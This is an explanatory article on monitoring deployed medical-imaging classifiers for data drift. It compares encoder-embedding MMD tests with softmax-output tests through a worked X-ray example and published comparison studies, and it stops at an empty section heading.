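# Monitoring a deployed model through another model's embeddings: false alarms and missed failures

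## The deployed model, the monitoring encoder and the two kinds of test

Embedding-based drift monitoring checks a deployed machine-learning model when the correct answers for its inputs are unknown. A second neural network, which takes no part in the predictions, converts the inputs into embeddings, and a statistical test checks whether recent embeddings differ from older ones. Users hope a change in the inputs will warn them early of a fall in performance. But the two networks can respond to different properties of the same input, so the test may raise an alarm while the model stays accurate, or raise none while the model fails.

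Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that assigns each chest X-ray to one of three classes: normal, pneumonia, or some other abnormality. This classifier is the *deployed model*, whose performance the monitoring should protect. It first turns an image into a long list of numbers, its *own features*. Its last layer, the *classifier head*, turns those features into one score per class (a *logit*), and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The correct diagnosis, or *label*, arrives months later, after follow-up tests or a second reading. The hospital already has labels for last autumn, which show that the model worked well then. Images from that period form the *reference sample*, and images from the past thirty days form the *current sample*.

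In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) studied an arrangement of this kind on records from Massachusetts General Hospital. They used a three-month reference window and a thirty-day window that moved forward one day at a time. They point out that continuous labelling by hand costs too much, and that when a model predicts a patient's future, there is no correct label yet. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of shared monitoring, hospitals often rely on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events.

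Without labels, the hospital can still check whether the inputs changed and whether the model's outputs changed. Neither check measures whether performance got worse, which is what the hospital wants to know.

### The encoder route

The *monitoring encoder* is a separate pretrained network that turns each X-ray into an *embedding*, a list of numbers used only for monitoring. The hospital embeds both samples and then shortens the lists, because the kind of test that follows loses much of its sensitivity on very long ones (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018, *Failing Loudly*). In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) keep 32 numbers per image, one for each of the directions along which the embeddings vary most (the first 32 principal components).

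Next comes a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The usual choice for embeddings is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a family of tests. The estimate combines three average similarities:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=S_{\mathrm{ref}}+S_{\mathrm{cur}}-2\,S_{\mathrm{between}}.$$

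Each $S$ is an average of $k(a,b)$ over pairs of embeddings $a$ and $b$, where $k$ is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. A common one is $k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled samples.

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference images, and the second is the same average for two current images. The third, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between a reference image and a current image. If all three averages are 0.60, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0, because images resemble those from the other period as much as those from their own. If the average across periods drops to 0.55, the estimate rises to 0.10. Chance can push the estimate slightly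 below zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A polynomial kernel of degree two is cruder and cannot distinguish distributions that share a mean and a variance. Even the best kernel compares only distributions of embeddings, and two different sets of X-rays can have the same embeddings.

How large must the estimate be to count as a change? A permutation test supplies the answer from the data. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which period an image came from. So the program pools the embeddings, shuffles them, deals them out again into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. It repeats this $B$ times and counts the number $b$ of shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

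$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles equal or exceed the real value, $p$ is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013, and a hospital that set its threshold at 0.05 gets an alarm. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that one is added to each count because the original arrangement is also a possible arrangement. Leaving it out allows p-values of exactly zero and causes too many rejections.

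Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* that shuffling keeps the false-positive rate under control even in small samples, where thresholds from large-sample theory may fail. But shuffling takes a lot of computing time. The work for one MMD grows with the square of the number of images, and *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) puts the usual number of shuffles between 100 and 1,000. The method also assumes that the images are independent of one another. Four mammograms from one examination are not, and shuffling them individually would produce too many alarms, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffle whole examinations.

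Another difficulty is that, as the samples grow, the test detects smaller and smaller differences, including ones with no practical importance. For this reason, Merkow and colleagues stopped using p-values and instead track the size of the difference between the two windows.

### The softmax route

The second test needs no encoder. The hospital collects the probabilities that the deployed model gave to every image in both samples, then compares the two sets one class at a time. This is called *black-box shift detection* (BBSD) in the literature, or more plainly the *softmax test*.

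For each class the program runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes the pneumonia probabilities, say, and works out for every value $z$ what share of each sample lies at or below $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$Z=\sup_z\,\lvert F_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-F_{\mathrm{cur}}(z)\rvert.$$

If 90% of reference images had a pneumonia probability of 0.2 or less, and only 78% of current images do, the gap at 0.2 is 0.12. The program runs one test for each of the three classes, which gives it three chances to raise an alarm by chance. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the threshold by the number of classes, so the program raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. With 2,000 reference and 500 current images, any gap above roughly 0.08 is enough to raise an alarm, and 0.12 is well above that.

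Both tests compress the image first, so both can miss a change that is lost in compression. The softmax test misses any change that doesn't alter the model's probabilities, and the encoder test misses any that the encoder doesn't represent. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such shifts are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very rare unless someone designs them. That seems too optimistic for medical images, since *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports a loss of the kind of detail on which some diagnoses depend.

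### Types of shift, and what the outputs reveal

Here $X$ is the image and $Y$ is its correct class. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of $X$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each class given the image, stays the same. This might happen when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. In a *prevalence shift*, which many papers call label shift, the class shares $P(Y)$ change while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, more patients have pneumonia in winter, but pneumonia looks the same in the images. In a *concept shift*, the correct class for the same image changes. For example, the radiologists might adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia that excludes some faint opacities they counted last year.

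Terms for these shifts vary between papers. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, prefer to name shifts by their cause. They distinguish population shift (different patients), acquisition shift (different scanners or protocols) and annotation shift (different labelling practice). *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* would drop the requirement that $P(Y\mid X)$ stay fixed under covariate shift, since an unmeasured factor often changes both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$. The stricter definition keeps the types distinct in theory, but real changes mix them. For example, a new clinic can bring different patients, a different scanner and different rates of disease at once.

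For prevalence shift, there is an exact result about the model's outputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a case similar to the hospital's. A pneumonia classifier is trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months it predicts pneumonia in about that share of clinic patients. In January the predicted share suddenly rises to 5%. The model has not changed, so the inputs must have. They ask whether the outputs show that the true share of patients with pneumonia has changed too.

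Consider only pneumonia against everything else. Let the model flag 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of the others, and let $\pi$ be the share of patients with pneumonia. The share of images flagged is

$$r=0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.1+0.7\,\pi.$$

At a prevalence of 5% the model flags 13.5% of images, and at 20% it flags 24%. Each flag rate corresponds to exactly one prevalence, so neither can change without the other. With more classes, the *confusion matrix* (the table of how often the model predicts each class for images of each true class) replaces the numbers 0.8 and 0.1. If that matrix is invertible, no two sets of class shares produce the same predicted shares. Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class shares change, provided that images within each class look as they did before, every class in the current data also occurred in the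 reference data, and the confusion matrix is invertible.

Invertibility fails when the model cannot tell certain classes apart. If the model flagged 30% of both sick and healthy people, the flag rate would stay at 30% whatever the prevalence. In a less extreme case, a model has separate classes for viral and bacterial pneumonia but guesses between them, so its outputs would not change in a winter when one replaced the other. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of hard classes, which sometimes restores invertibility, or merging the classes that the model confuses, which means learning nothing about the split between them.

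If the appearance of images within a class changes, only one direction of the result still holds, namely that a change in the outputs implies a change in the inputs. Unchanged outputs no longer guarantee anything. Suppose that prevalence doubles from 5% to 10% in the same month that a new scanner cuts the model's detection rate from 80% to 45%. The model now flags 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 13.5% of images, the same rate as before, but misses more than half of the pneumonia cases. A softmax test on the full probabilities might still detect a change in their distribution, but this is not guaranteed. A change in the outputs also no longer points to a change in disease, since the scanner alone could have caused it. Comparing the softmax test with encoder tests in such conditions therefore requires experiments, and the published results conflict. The softmax test did best among the methods that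 Rabanser and colleagues compared, but Roschewitz and colleagues found it weak at detecting changes of scanner and patient sex.

### When a shift is harmful

A shift is *harmful* if it worsens a stated performance measure of the deployed model, and *harmless* otherwise. The measure has to be stated because the same shift can be harmful by one measure and harmless by another.

In the pneumonia example, suppose the model gives each flagged image a probability of 0.30 and each unflagged image 0.01, which is about right at a prevalence of 5%. Prevalence then rises to 20% and nothing else changes. The *AUC*, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (a tie counts as half), stays at 0.85 because it does not depend on prevalence. The *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, rises from about 0.04 to about 0.12, where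 lower is better. Part of that rise reflects a harder mix of patients, because even a model with its probabilities corrected for the new prevalence would score about 0.09. The rest comes from probabilities that are now much too low. A hospital can still use the model just as well to decide which image a radiologist reads first, but if it treats patients above a fixed probability, it can now miss some whose true risk is above that threshold.

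The same holds across diagnoses. In Merkow and colleagues' data, the AUC for an enlarged heart fell during the COVID-19 pandemic while the AUC for lung opacity rose, so it is unclear what "the model got worse" means without naming the diagnosis.

Covariate shift has no fixed effect on accuracy either. The correct answer for each image stays the same, but the mix of images changes. Average accuracy falls if the new mix contains more of the images on which the model was always weak, and rises if it contains fewer.

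### Why operators choose a separate encoder

The hospital could run an MMD test on the deployed model's own features, but it often has no access to them. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe all FDA-cleared radiology models in clinical use as black boxes, which rules out methods that need a model's weights, training data or intermediate outputs. Some products return only a yes or a no, so the hospital can compare the rate of positive answers between periods but has no probabilities to test. An outside encoder needs only the images, which the hospital already has.

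One encoder can also serve many models. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the radiology group at Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into practice since 2019. A department with that many models could embed each image once and use the embedding to monitor every model that reads that type of image.

Earlier monitors often relied on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, and each hospital had to train one on local images. Merkow and colleagues object that this training is expensive and that retraining the encoder changes all the embeddings, so old distances can't be compared with new ones. A fixed, pretrained encoder avoids both problems because each hospital can use it unchanged.

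Roschewitz and colleagues add a reason for using a separate encoder that applies even where the deployed model's own features are available. Training a network for a diagnosis skews its features towards that diagnosis, whereas a self-supervised encoder, which learns from images without labels, keeps more of the other information in the image. The encoder is therefore better at detecting that the images have changed, but it also responds to many things that do not affect the deployed model. Merkow and colleagues acknowledge this. They use their encoder to describe the general appearance of an image and a separate component, which tracks the deployed model's outputs, to detect changes that matter to the diagnosis.

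### Four possible results

An encoder test ends in alarm or silence, and meanwhile the deployed model has or has not got worse. In the hospital, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Performance holds | Performance gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | A new scanner gives images a different grain, and the model reads them as well as before. | A new scanner blurs faint opacities, and the model misses pneumonia. |
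| **Silence** | The patients, scanners and definitions stay as they were. | Radiologists adopt a new definition of pneumonia. The images look the same, but more of the model's answers are wrong. |

Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, recognise that input shifts need not affect the model, which can lead to false alarms, and that some drift changes how to interpret the data without changing the data, which can lead to missed failures. The softmax test has the same four possible results, and it cannot detect a fall in performance that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Even an alarm that coincides with harm may be luck. For example, the encoder could be responding to the new scanner's image grain in the same month that the definition of pneumonia changed.

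The standard statistical terms for a test's mistakes do not fit these cases. A *Type I error* is an alarm when the two distributions are the same, and a *Type II error* is the absence of an alarm when they differ. In the upper left cell, the distributions do differ, so the test is right about the images, and the alarm is false only as a statement about the model. In the lower right cell, the images have not changed, so the test is also right not to raise an alarm. A stricter threshold would make accidental alarms rarer, and a larger sample would make real changes in the images easier to detect, but neither would show whether a change in the images matters to the hospital's classifier.

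## A worked example in which the tests disagree

This example represents each X-ray by three numbers, which are enough to make an encoder test and a test on the model's outputs disagree, and few enough to check by hand. The *lesion feature* $u$ measures how much an image looks like one with a lesion. Brightness $v$ and background texture $w$ are unrelated to disease. Half of the patients have a lesion. For patients with a lesion, $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, written $N(+1,1)$, and for the others it follows $N(-1,1)$. Brightness and texture both follow $N(0,1)$, and the three numbers are independent within each class.

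The deployed model uses only $u$. Its logit is $2u$, which gives the correct probability of a lesion for these two distributions, and it predicts a lesion whenever $u$ is above zero. A patient with a lesion has $u>0$ with probability $\Phi(1)=0.841$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. By symmetry, the model is right equally often about patients without a lesion, so its accuracy is 84.1%.

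The monitoring encoder outputs two coordinates, brightness $v$ and a texture coordinate $w+0.1u$. The second includes a small contribution from the lesion feature $u$, which the texture term $w$ mostly masks.

The reference and current samples hold 200 cases each, and a z-test compares their means:

$$z=\frac{\text{current mean}-\text{reference mean}}{\sqrt{s_{\mathrm{ref}}^2/200+s_{\mathrm{cur}}^2/200}},$$

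where $s^2$ is the variance in each sample. The test raises an alarm if $z$ lies beyond ±1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Comparing means is cruder than an MMD test with a good kernel, but Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2019), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, propose much the same thing for real images, a test on the average embedding from a pretrained network. They note that with a fixed network such a test is not guaranteed to detect every difference.

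If nothing changes, the denominator for brightness is $\sqrt{1/200+1/200}=0.1$. The lesion feature has variance 2 across both classes (1 within each class and 1 from the gap between them), so its denominator is 0.141. The texture coordinate has variance $1+0.01\times2=1.02$, so its denominator is 0.101.

The table gives the results of four changes. The z-values are expected values, and the z-values from any one pair of samples would scatter around them by about 1.

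| Change | Accuracy | AUC | z, model's logit | z, encoder's brightness | z, encoder's texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 0.921 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness rises by 0.5 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Lesion feature rises by 1 in both classes | 73.9% | 0.921 | 7.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| New scanner reverses the lesion feature in 20% of cases | 70.5% | 0.753 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% of labels flip | 77.3% | 0.837 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

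### Brighter images

Suppose a technician changes the exposure settings and $v$ rises by 0.5 in every image. The encoder test gives $z=0.5/0.1=5$, which would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons. The model never uses brightness, so neither its outputs nor its accuracy change.

### A stronger lesion signal

Next, new processing software sharpens the images and raises $u$ by 1 in both classes. Its distribution is now $N(2,1)$ for patients with a lesion and $N(0,1)$ for the others. The model finds $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$ of lesions, more than before, but it clears only $\Phi(0)=50\%$ of the patients without one. Accuracy falls to the average of these two rates, 73.9%.

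The logit rises by 2 and its denominator is 0.283, so $z=7.1$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version of the softmax test also raises an alarm, because the largest gap between the two distributions is 0.24 and the threshold at this sample size is about 0.14. The change would be detectable even if the product returned only yes or no, since the share of positive answers rises from 50% to 73.9%, a z of about 5.

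In the encoder, brightness does not change and the texture coordinate rises by only 0.1, which gives $z=0.1/0.101\approx1$. A test on that coordinate would raise an alarm about 17% of the time.

The shift lowers accuracy but doesn't change the AUC. The difference in $u$ between a random patient with a lesion and one without follows $N(2,2)$ both before and after the shift, so the AUC, which is the probability that this difference is positive, stays at $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=0.921$. Moving the decision threshold from 0 to 1 would restore the original accuracy.

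An alarm on the outputs can be false too. If the share of patients with a lesion rises from 50% to 75% and nothing else changes, the mean of $u$ rises by 0.5 and the logit test gives a z of about 3.7. Accuracy stays at 84.1% because the model is equally accurate in both classes.

### A scanner that reverses the lesion feature

In the next case, 20% of patients, both with and without lesions, go through a new scanner. It adds 2 to $v$ and reverses the sign of $u$, roughly as if it stored lesions as photographic negatives. The model is right on 15.9% of those images. Overall accuracy falls to $0.8\times84.1\%+0.2\times15.9\%=70.5\%$, the largest drop of the four cases.

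The outputs don't reveal the failure. Reversing the sign swaps $N(+1,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$, and because the classes are the same size, the distribution of $u$ over all patients doesn't change. However, the scanner has reversed neither image in 64% of random pairs, one in 32%, and both in 4%, so the AUC falls to $0.64\times0.921+0.32\times0.5+0.04\times0.079=0.753$.

The encoder does detect a change. Average brightness rises by $0.2\times2=0.4$. Mixing two scanners also raises the variance of brightness to $1+0.2\times0.8\times2^2=1.64$, so the denominator of $z$ is $\sqrt{(1+1.64)/200}=0.115$ and $z$ is 3.5.

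The encoder's alarm might be a success in practice, but it would be just as strong if the new scanner only added 2 to brightness and left the lesion feature alone. The encoder's two coordinates would have exactly the same joint distribution as with the reversing scanner, while the model's accuracy would remain 84.1%. The alarm shows that the images have become brighter, but not whether the model still classifies them accurately. Someone could check that quickly with 20 labelled images from the new scanner, since the model would get about 3 right if the scanner reverses the lesion feature and about 17 if it doesn't.

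### New labels for the same images

Finally, 10% of labels flip at random while the images stay the same. Accuracy falls to $0.9\times84.1\%+0.1\times15.9\%=77.3\%$, and the AUC to $0.81\times0.921+0.18\times0.5+0.01\times0.079=0.837$. Everything the hospital can compute without labels has the same distribution as before, so each test raises alarms only at its chance rate of 5%, at any sample size. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports this pattern for models of tabular data, and a later section describes real cases.

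### What a representation lets a test see

A test cannot detect a change that its representation maps to the same distribution, however many images it compares. As Lipton and colleagues point out, an unchanged distribution of outputs still rules some things out, since the same share of images must fall into any range of outputs the hospital picks. With the reversing scanner, the model calls half of the images lesions before and after the change, but the outputs don't show that many of the patients in that half are now the wrong ones.

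A second rule is that if the outputs can be computed from a representation, any shift in the outputs must also exist in the representation. If the representation kept the same distribution, the outputs would too. The rule applies to the deployed model's full features, because the classifier head computes the logits from them alone. The reverse does not hold, because features can shift while every output stays the same. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) produced such shifts in real X-ray classifiers, as a later section explains.

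A separate encoder offers no such guarantee. In the example, nobody can recover $u$ from $v$ and $w+0.1u$. The sharper images still affect the embeddings, because the texture coordinate includes $0.1u$, but if that coordinate were just $w$, no sample size would reveal the change. Pretraining can also make an encoder insensitive to some changes, since many methods train it to give altered copies of an image similar embeddings. According to *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026), this makes the encoder insensitive to variations in lighting and colour. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that adding such alterations to one model's training weakened the traces of cameras and image processing in its embeddings.

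### Why a visible change can go undetected

A change that exists in the embeddings may still be too faint for the test. *Power* is the probability that a test raises an alarm when there is a real change. For a change of size $\delta$ in a coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$, a z-test reaches 80% power when each sample holds about

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

cases. Here 1.96 is the alarm threshold, and 0.84 is the value below which a standard normal variable falls 80% of the time. With the sharper images, the texture coordinate has $\delta=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=1.02$, so $n$ is about 1,600. If the hospital applies the Bonferroni correction because it tests two coordinates, it needs about 1,900. The expected z grows only with the square root of the sample size, so doubling it takes four times as many images. In MMD tests too, power in large samples depends mainly on the ratio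 of the difference to the noise, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) explains.

A hospital that reads 200 X-rays a week would need eight weeks to collect 1,600, and by then the model would have made about 160 more mistakes than usual. The larger sample would also make the encoder test more sensitive to brightness. With 1,600 cases per sample, the test would raise an alarm 81% of the time after a rise of just 0.1 in $v$, which does not reduce accuracy, and about as often after a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy.

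Rabanser and colleagues applied artificial shifts to small benchmark images and measured how sample size affected detection. When a shift affected every image, the softmax test detected it in 64% of runs with 100 current images. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the test detected it in 25% of runs with 100 images and only 66% with 10,000. In the worked example, a shift that affects fewer images is also harder to detect. If the reversing scanner handles 5% of patients instead of 20%, accuracy still falls to 80.7%, but the z for brightness drops from 3.5 to about 1.

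Whether a shift is detected also depends on the test. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and applied it to another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They ran several tests on the classifier's own features, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while a test based on Hellinger distance rarely detected it in small windows but improved as the windows grew.

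#### Shortening the embedding

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the reference images vary most, but a harmful change may occur in other directions. If brightness in the example had a variance of 4 and the hospital kept only one component, PCA would keep brightness and drop the texture coordinate. The sharper images would then be undetectable at any sample size.

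Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which account for about 80% of the variance in one of their image sets, so their test did not use the rest. Badea and colleagues reduced 1,024 features to 64 components, then constructed a change that lay entirely outside those components. Their test raised no alarm in six attempts. Truncation had little effect on how often their test detected ordinary alterations such as blur, noise and rotation. It raised an alarm in 92% of cases with 16 components and 98% with 256.

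There is even reason to expect the discarded directions to be more sensitive. Suppose two measurements each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The main component follows their sum and has variance 1.9, while the minor component follows their difference and has variance 0.1. If the mean of one measurement rises by 1, both components move by 0.71, which is about half a standard deviation for the main component and more than two for the minor one. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, proves that the minor component is always more sensitive when only one mean changes. In simulations with 20 and 100 dimensions, minor components were also more sensitive on average. There are exceptions, such as when both means rise equally and only the main component moves.

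#### Irrelevant dimensions

Keeping every coordinate is also risky. Suppose the hospital squares the z-values of all coordinates, adds them up and compares the total with what chance would produce. The new scanner adds about 12 to the total, however many coordinates there are. But each unchanged coordinate adds noise, and the threshold for an alarm rises from 3.8 with one coordinate to 124 with a hundred and 1,075 with a thousand. Power falls from 94% for brightness alone to 21% with 99 irrelevant coordinates and 9% with 999. Testing each of the thousand coordinates separately, with a Bonferroni correction, has more power here (about 28%) because the whole change is in one of them.

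MMD tests have a similar problem. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) compares two normal distributions that differ by a fixed amount in one of $d$ coordinates. With a Gaussian kernel whose width is set from the median distance, as is usual, the squared MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/d$, so going from 100 coordinates to 1,000 makes it about ten times smaller. Power fell as $d$ grew for every kernel width tested, although more data could still make up for the loss. Truncation can help in such cases. In one simulation in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025), where the distributions differed only in their spread, a truncated MMD test had 69.2% power, compared with 11.3% for a standard MMD test that combines several kernels.

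The loss of power depends on how many of the embedding's coordinates a change affects. Reddi and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which every coordinate moved and power hardly fell with dimension. They consider that comparison unfair because each added coordinate increases the total difference between the distributions, but such changes may well occur in monitoring. A new scanner that alters the look of the whole image could move hundreds of coordinates at once, while a change confined to small lesions might move only a few. If so, an encoder test would detect the new scanner much sooner than the change in the lesions, even if only the lesion change affects the diagnosis.

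## Softmax tests against encoders in three comparison studies

In the worked example, a reader can calculate how each change affects each number. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and nobody can predict which ones a new scanner will change. Researchers therefore compare tests by experiment. They make a known change to a set of images, draw many random samples, run each test on every sample and report the *detection rate*, the share of runs in which the test raises an alarm.

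Three comparison studies included the softmax test. Two of them, by Rabanser and colleagues and by Roschewitz and colleagues, had conflicting results, as noted earlier. In the third, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), Koch, Baumgartner and Berens found the softmax test weaker than a competing one on most shifts.

### Artificial shifts in small images

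Rabanser and colleagues used two standard collections of tiny images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They trained a classifier on each collection and simulated ten shifts in images that the classifier had not seen. Six shifts altered the pictures, either with random noise or with rotation, displacement and zoom, each at three strengths. A *knock-out* shift, a form of prevalence shift, removed images of one class. An *adversarial* shift made small changes to each image, calculated to make the classifier err. The last two combined altered pictures with altered class shares. The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and they repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

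The researchers compared the softmax test with tests on raw pixels and on versions of the images reduced to 32 numbers by PCA, a random projection, a trained autoencoder or an autoencoder with random weights. They also tried a *domain classifier*, a network that learns to distinguish reference images from current ones. If it can do so better than chance on images it has not seen, the two samples differ.

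The table gives detection rates averaged over the ten shifts and both collections. MMD tests use at most 1,000 current images because the computation they require grows quickly with sample size.

| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
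| Trained autoencoder, MMD | 38% | 59% | – |
| PCA, MMD | 38% | 55% | – |
| Random projection, MMD | 31% | 54% | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | – |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared test | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The softmax test leads by nine points at 1,000 images, and about half of that lead comes from the adversarial shift, which it detected in 83% of runs, compared with 40% for MMD on the untrained autoencoder. Without that shift, the averages would be 69% for the softmax test and 64% for the autoencoder test. An adversarial change barely alters the image but is designed to change the classifier's outputs, so it favours a test on those outputs. Under strong noise, which alters the whole image, the autoencoder test detected the shift in every run and the softmax test in 87%.

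The encoders in this comparison were also weak. The best had random weights, and training an autoencoder to reconstruct the images did not improve on it. None was pretrained on a large outside collection of photographs, and modern self-supervised encoders were not yet available; SimCLR, which Roschewitz and colleagues later used, dates from 2020. The result is therefore good evidence that a softmax test can beat MMD on a poor encoder, but it does not settle how the test compares with MMD on the encoders a hospital would choose today. A reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues also found it odd to average results over digits and photographs, and such an average can hide a method that works on only one of them.

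#### A first attempt to judge harm

Many shifts are harmless, so Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to identify the harmful ones. The domain classifier selects the current images that it most confidently classifies as current. Someone labels those images, and if the deployed model gets many of them wrong, the shift counts as harmful.

The tests raised alarms when MNIST digits were rotated, displaced and zoomed by a medium amount, and accuracy fell further as the share of altered digits grew. In another example, the reference sample showed 100 objects photographed from angles of 0° to 175°, and the current sample showed the same objects from 180° to 355°. The tests raised alarms again, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

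Their tests even found a shift between MNIST's original training and test images, which researchers usually treat as two samples from one source. Sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the sorting method classified the difference as harmless.

Rabanser and colleagues estimate that the method needs labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. But it selects the most unusual images, and the model may fail on those while doing well on the rest. The model may also do well on the selected images and fail on others. For example, if every image from a new clinic has a black border, the domain classifier may select images by their borders and miss the blurred ones that the model misreads. Reviewers called this part of the work preliminary, and one asked for a discussion of when it fails.

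### Retinal screening

Koch and colleagues ran the comparison on real medical images, using 130,486 photographs of the retina from 31,805 patients in California. Their classifier grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe). It chose the right grade for 87% of test images and found 66% of *referable* cases, those of grade 2 or above. The researchers consider 66% too low for clinical use, but they built the classifier only to study monitoring.

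They made most of the shifts by filling the current sample with a single subgroup: images of only adequate quality, patients with other eye diseases, women, or patients of one ethnic group. The reference sample contained all of these groups, so these shifts changed only the proportions. For another shift, they used images too poor to grade, which the reference sample did not contain.

Besides the softmax test, they ran two tests that learn from the samples. One trained a domain classifier on some of the reference and current images, then compared its average scores on the remaining images from each set. The other trained a network to learn a kernel for MMD by making the distance between the two training samples as large as possible. Unlike the encoder tests described so far, this *deep kernel* test has no pretrained encoder, so the network must learn its features from the images being compared.

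The domain classifier did best overall. With 500 training images and 500 current images, it detected the change in image quality and the change to patients with other eye diseases in every run. The softmax test did equally well on other eye diseases with only 100 current images, probably because those diseases affect the grades that the model assigns. But only the domain classifier detected the changes to women and to Latin American patients, who make up about 70% of the collection. For women, it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%, which is understandable, since human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph.

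The deep kernel did worst at detecting the shift in image quality. With 1,000 training images and 500 current ones, it detected the shift in 42% of runs, while the domain classifier detected it in all of them. Low resolution explains little of the gap. The researchers shrank the images for the MMD test from 512 pixels across to 96 to save memory, but a domain classifier still detected the shift in 98% of runs on the same small images. Koch and colleagues suspect that the deep kernel was harder to train well, because researchers have more experience training classifiers than maximising MMD between small batches of images.

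An earlier version of the experiment suggests that the amount of training data matters too. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) trained the deep kernel on the whole training set, and it detected the quality shift in 94% of runs with 500 current images. When they cut the training set to 1% of its size and used 100 current images, the deep kernel detected the shift in 14% of runs and the domain classifier in 72%.

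The deep kernel also did better than the softmax test in some experiments in the earlier study. Koch and colleagues covered parts of MNIST digits with rectangles in half of the reference images and all of the current ones, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.9%. Both learned tests detected the change reliably with 100 images, while the softmax test had low power even with 500. The result was similar for lymph-node slides from five hospitals when the current sample came from only one of them. The deep kernel detected this shift well from about 50 images, whereas the softmax test was much weaker and its results varied from hospital to hospital. The tumour detector's accuracy ranged from 76% to 93% across the five hospitals, so some of these shifts would have mattered.

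The domain classifier was successful, but it requires training a new classifier for every current sample. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this highly impractical for continuous monitoring and left the method out of their own comparison.

### X-rays, mammograms and fixed encoders

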